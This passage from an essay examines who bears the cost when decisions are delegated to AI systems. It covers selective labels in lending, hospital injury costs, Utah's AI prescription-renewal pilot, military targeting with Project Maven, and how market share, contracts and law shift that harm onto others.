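| | Current version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly approved | 20 | 10 |
| Loss the lender sees | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 50 | 90 |
| Loss to refused applicants | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Both losses together | $450,000 | $550,000 |

The stricter version has halved the losses in the lender's reports, but total harm has risen by $100,000. A competitor that keeps the current version will look badly run. Competition therefore pushes lenders to correct only one of the system's two errors.

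The lender loses the profit on a good loan when it wrongly refuses one. If that profit is $600, the 40 extra refusals cost it $24,000. But the stricter version saves it $100,000 on defaults, so it would choose that version even if it could see every mistake.

Real lenders have this gap in their data on a large scale. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the American online lending platform LendingClub. The 2012 sample includes 53,367 issued loans, and borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of them, or 16%. LendingClub turned down 337,277 applications, more than six for every loan it made, and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid. The refused applications are also hard to compare with the issued loans, because a refused application shows the amount requested, while the record of an issued loan may show a smaller amount set by the credit department.

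Researchers call this the selective labels problem. As *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains, the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. This can make an error permanent. If a system wrongly treats every bakery as a bad risk, no bakery gets a loan, so no repayment can correct the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls training only on accepted applicants a naive solution. The paper notes that judges face the same gap with bail, because they can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release the defendant.

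Lenders have a workaround called reject inference, which uses the records of accepted applicants to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. But *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* cites a 2004 study by Jonathan Crook and John Banasik that found the assumption behind reject inference holds only under narrow conditions.

Lending to some refused applicants at random would give a direct answer, but it is expensive. Suppose the lender in the example refuses 300 people, of whom 250 would default. If it lends to 30 of the 300 at random, it will find about five good borrowers and lose $250,000 on the other 25. It can lose less by making smaller loans or by choosing only people who just missed the cutoff, but with the second method it will learn nothing about good borrowers whom the system scored very badly.

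A cheaper method uses disagreement among decision-makers. If a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random, the lenient officers will approve some people whom the strict ones would have refused, and the bank can see how those loans turn out. Once a single AI system decides every application, the bank has no lenient officers to compare it with, so delegation can remove the evidence that would show whether it was premature.

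Bad loans can harm borrowers as well as lenders. In September 2026, the subprime car lender Credit Acceptance agreed to provide $710 million in restitution and debt relief to settle predatory lending allegations from 41 state attorneys general (Berry, 2026, *Subprime auto lender agrees to $710M settlement with states*). The case isn't about AI, but it shows why an approval can also be the wrong decision for the borrower.

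### Refusals that cost nothing and refusals that pay

Lending is one of many areas where the decision determines which outcomes are observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on this problem, known as selective labels, in hiring, diagnostic testing, child welfare, student placement and social media moderation.

An employer or lender at least loses a little when it wrongly rejects an applicant, so better information would give it some reason to change. It might discover a group of good applicants that its competitors were also ignoring.

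The insurers and welfare agencies described earlier could gain from their errors, so better information alone wouldn't make them change. The correction has to come from a court, a regulator, or an appeals process easy enough for most people to use.

### Who pays for a medical injury?

Hospitals have paid for little of the harm they cause. In *Who Pays for Medical Errors?*, Mello, Studdert and colleagues (2007) used patient records from 1992 to estimate the cost of 465 injuries from treatment at 24 hospitals in Utah and Colorado. They counted extra care, lost earnings, housework the patient could no longer do and, where the hospital had been negligent, pain and suffering. On average, a hospital bore 22% of the cost, through malpractice premiums and care it couldn't bill for. Patients, their families and health insurers bore the rest.

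The hospitals caused an average of $2,013 in injury costs per admission and paid $238, or 12%. The 22% figure is higher because it averages each hospital's own share, and a few hospitals with low injury costs pull it up. One of them paid more in premiums than its injuries cost.

Only 2.5% of the patients injured by negligence made a claim, and injuries not caused by negligence don't qualify for compensation. Hospitals could also often charge an insurer for treating the injuries they had caused.

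The study is an imperfect guide to AI because its data are more than thirty years old, the errors were human, and the figures leave out lost reputation. Patients may also be quicker to sue over a machine's mistake. But under similar rules, a hospital that delegated treatment decisions to an AI system would have a financial reason to stop only if its savings were less than about a fifth of the expected harm.

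Utah has begun to let AI make a small medical decision, whether to renew a prescription. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic, which charges $4. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, explains that a state program lets officials waive laws for AI companies, and that they waived the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe for Doctronic's service. Under the pilot's design, physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewals go out and the next 1,000 afterward. The system then works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician.

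The numbers so far are small. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic received 2,317 requests by the end of September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But in 13 of the renewals physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had already objected to the pilot, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges.

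If one renewal in 10,000 caused $50,000 of harm, the expected harm would be $5 per renewal, more than the $4 fee. The pilot could still be worthwhile, because a patient who can't get to a doctor may otherwise stop taking the medicine. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) names the shortage of providers and the cost of visits as the problems the pilot is meant to address.

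It is unclear who would pay for a bad renewal. Unless the customer opts out, Doctronic's *Terms of Service* send disputes to individual arbitration and rule out class actions. Researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic say the terms also cap damages. But the company carries malpractice insurance, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves all legal remedies for anyone the AI harms. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that the rules on liability for AI's part in medical decisions are still unsettled.

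The draft agreement does deal well with wrongful refusals. Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepts and denies, and how often reviewing physicians agree with each kind of decision. A physician can judge a refused renewal from the patient's file, without waiting to see what happens. Lenders can't judge a refused loan application as confidently, but a regulator could still require them to have people review a sample of refusals.

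### Military decisions

If a targeting system misses an enemy position, the army's own soldiers may die, and commanders will hear about it quickly. Armies are therefore under strong pressure to correct such misses, but under much less pressure to correct a system that mistakes civilians for enemies, because the civilians bear the harm.

In 2019, American special forces raided the Islamic State leader's compound in Syria. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program, detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm workers and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, a father of five. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

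A person approved that strike, so it is closer to taking AI advice than to delegating. But witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Victims can rarely trace the error to its source. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's part in the raid became public only this year, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and that the number of strikes it assisted in Iraq and Syria is still classified. After American strikes killed more than 150 people at a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026, people speculated that old intelligence or AI was to blame. More than five months later, the military had still not released its findings.

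The military decides whether to pay. Congress authorizes $3 million a year for payments to civilians harmed in American operations, but the campaign group CIVIC found that the Pentagon made no such payments in 2020 or 2022 and only one in 2021. Larger sums usually require a government to take up the case. In 1988 an American warship with a new, highly automated air defense system shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, after errors by both the crew and the system. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million after eight years of litigation (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, *From Promise to Peril*, 2026). Britain has paid £32 million in more than 6,600 cases from Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of less than £5,000 each.

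Armies have some reason of their own to spare civilians. In its 2022 plan on civilian harm, the Pentagon called reducing that harm critical to long-term success on the battlefield. But an army has to count its errors to learn from them, and the Pentagon has been cutting back on counting. The DoW Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had ended funding for its data system on civilian harm and lost or reassigned many of the staff. Thompson and colleagues write that AI assessments have replaced human analysts, so the checking has also been delegated to AI.

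Pentagon assessments put civilian deaths from American operations at 153 in 2025, up from two in 2024, as Singh and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters. All 153 died in three strikes in Yemen, and the figures don't link any of the deaths to AI. Legislators and inspectors can demand answers, but neither can quickly make an army stop using an AI system.

### How a decision changes sides

The same decision can move from one side to the other without any change in the AI system.

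Scale is the simplest reason the harm from delegating to AI can fall mostly on others. A company that lets an AI agent update an internal program pays for its own outages. If the company then releases the program and 10,000 other firms build it into their products, a bug that costs each firm $2,000 does $20 million of damage, nearly all of it outside the company. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's shares fell sharply, but it kept about 97% of its subscription business, perhaps because replacing security software is a lot of work. The error didn't involve AI, but an agent that releases updates without review could make a similar one.

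Market share matters because it determines whether people can go elsewhere. Suppose 45 of the 50 people the lender wrongly refused get a loan from a rival, after a delay that costs each $200. The harm falls from $250,000 to $34,000, and the rivals profit by correcting the mistake. If the lender dominates the area, or its rivals use the same model, perhaps only ten find another loan, and the harm is $202,000. Similarly, a landlord whose software sets rents too high will have empty apartments, unless other landlords' software also sets them too high.

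Contracts between firms can shift the cost of harm back to the delegator. Mello and colleagues describe how HealthPartners, an American health insurer, barred hospitals from charging for the consequences of certain errors that should never happen, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Congress authorized Medicare to withhold payment for some hospital infections from 2008. Neither change required a patient to sue.

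Law can make those who delegate to AI bear more or less of the harm. American regulators used to pursue lenders whose rules disadvantaged a racial or other protected group, even unintentionally, which lawyers call disparate impact. This gave lenders a reason to look for wrongful refusals that didn't show up in their accounts, at least when those refusals fell on one group. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026, in line with other federal agencies. Civil rights groups are fighting part of the change in court. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the second lawsuit against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rollback of its lending rules. If the rollback stands, lenders in states with weak laws of their own will have less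 reason to check whom their AI systems turn away.

### Doesn't every decision affect someone else?

One could object that this sorting is too coarse, because nearly every decision has some effect on outsiders. Even a bad trade may put a few employees out of work. If any such effect prevented the market from correcting a decision, the market could correct almost nothing.

The potential loss to society depends on the share of the harm that the decision-maker does not bear. Suppose a delegation has an expected harm of $1 million, so it is premature if the gain is smaller than that. A firm that bears 95% of the harm will make the wrong choice only if the gain is between $950,000 and $1 million, so society can lose at most $50,000. A hospital that bears 22%, like the average one in Mello and colleagues' study, will make the wrong choice for any gain between $220,000 and $1 million, so society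 can lose up to $780,000.

A small effect on outsiders therefore causes few mistakes, and those mistakes do little damage relative to the harm at stake. Trading losses and bad loans can still count as problems that markets correct, even though they hurt some outsiders.

For the largest risks, the dollar amount of harm that falls on others matters as well as the percentage. If a firm bore 95% of an expected harm of $50 billion, other people would still bear $2.5 billion, which is worth a regulator's attention.

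Measuring the share takes a lot of work. The research behind the 22% began with physicians reading the records of 14,732 hospital stays to find injuries, many of which had never led to a claim. A lender could commission a similar review of its refusals, but the reviewers would have to guess which applicants would have repaid. The entries for lending and military decisions are fairly reliable without such a study, because so much of the harm clearly falls on other people. The entries for research projects and shared code are less certain, and better data could change them.
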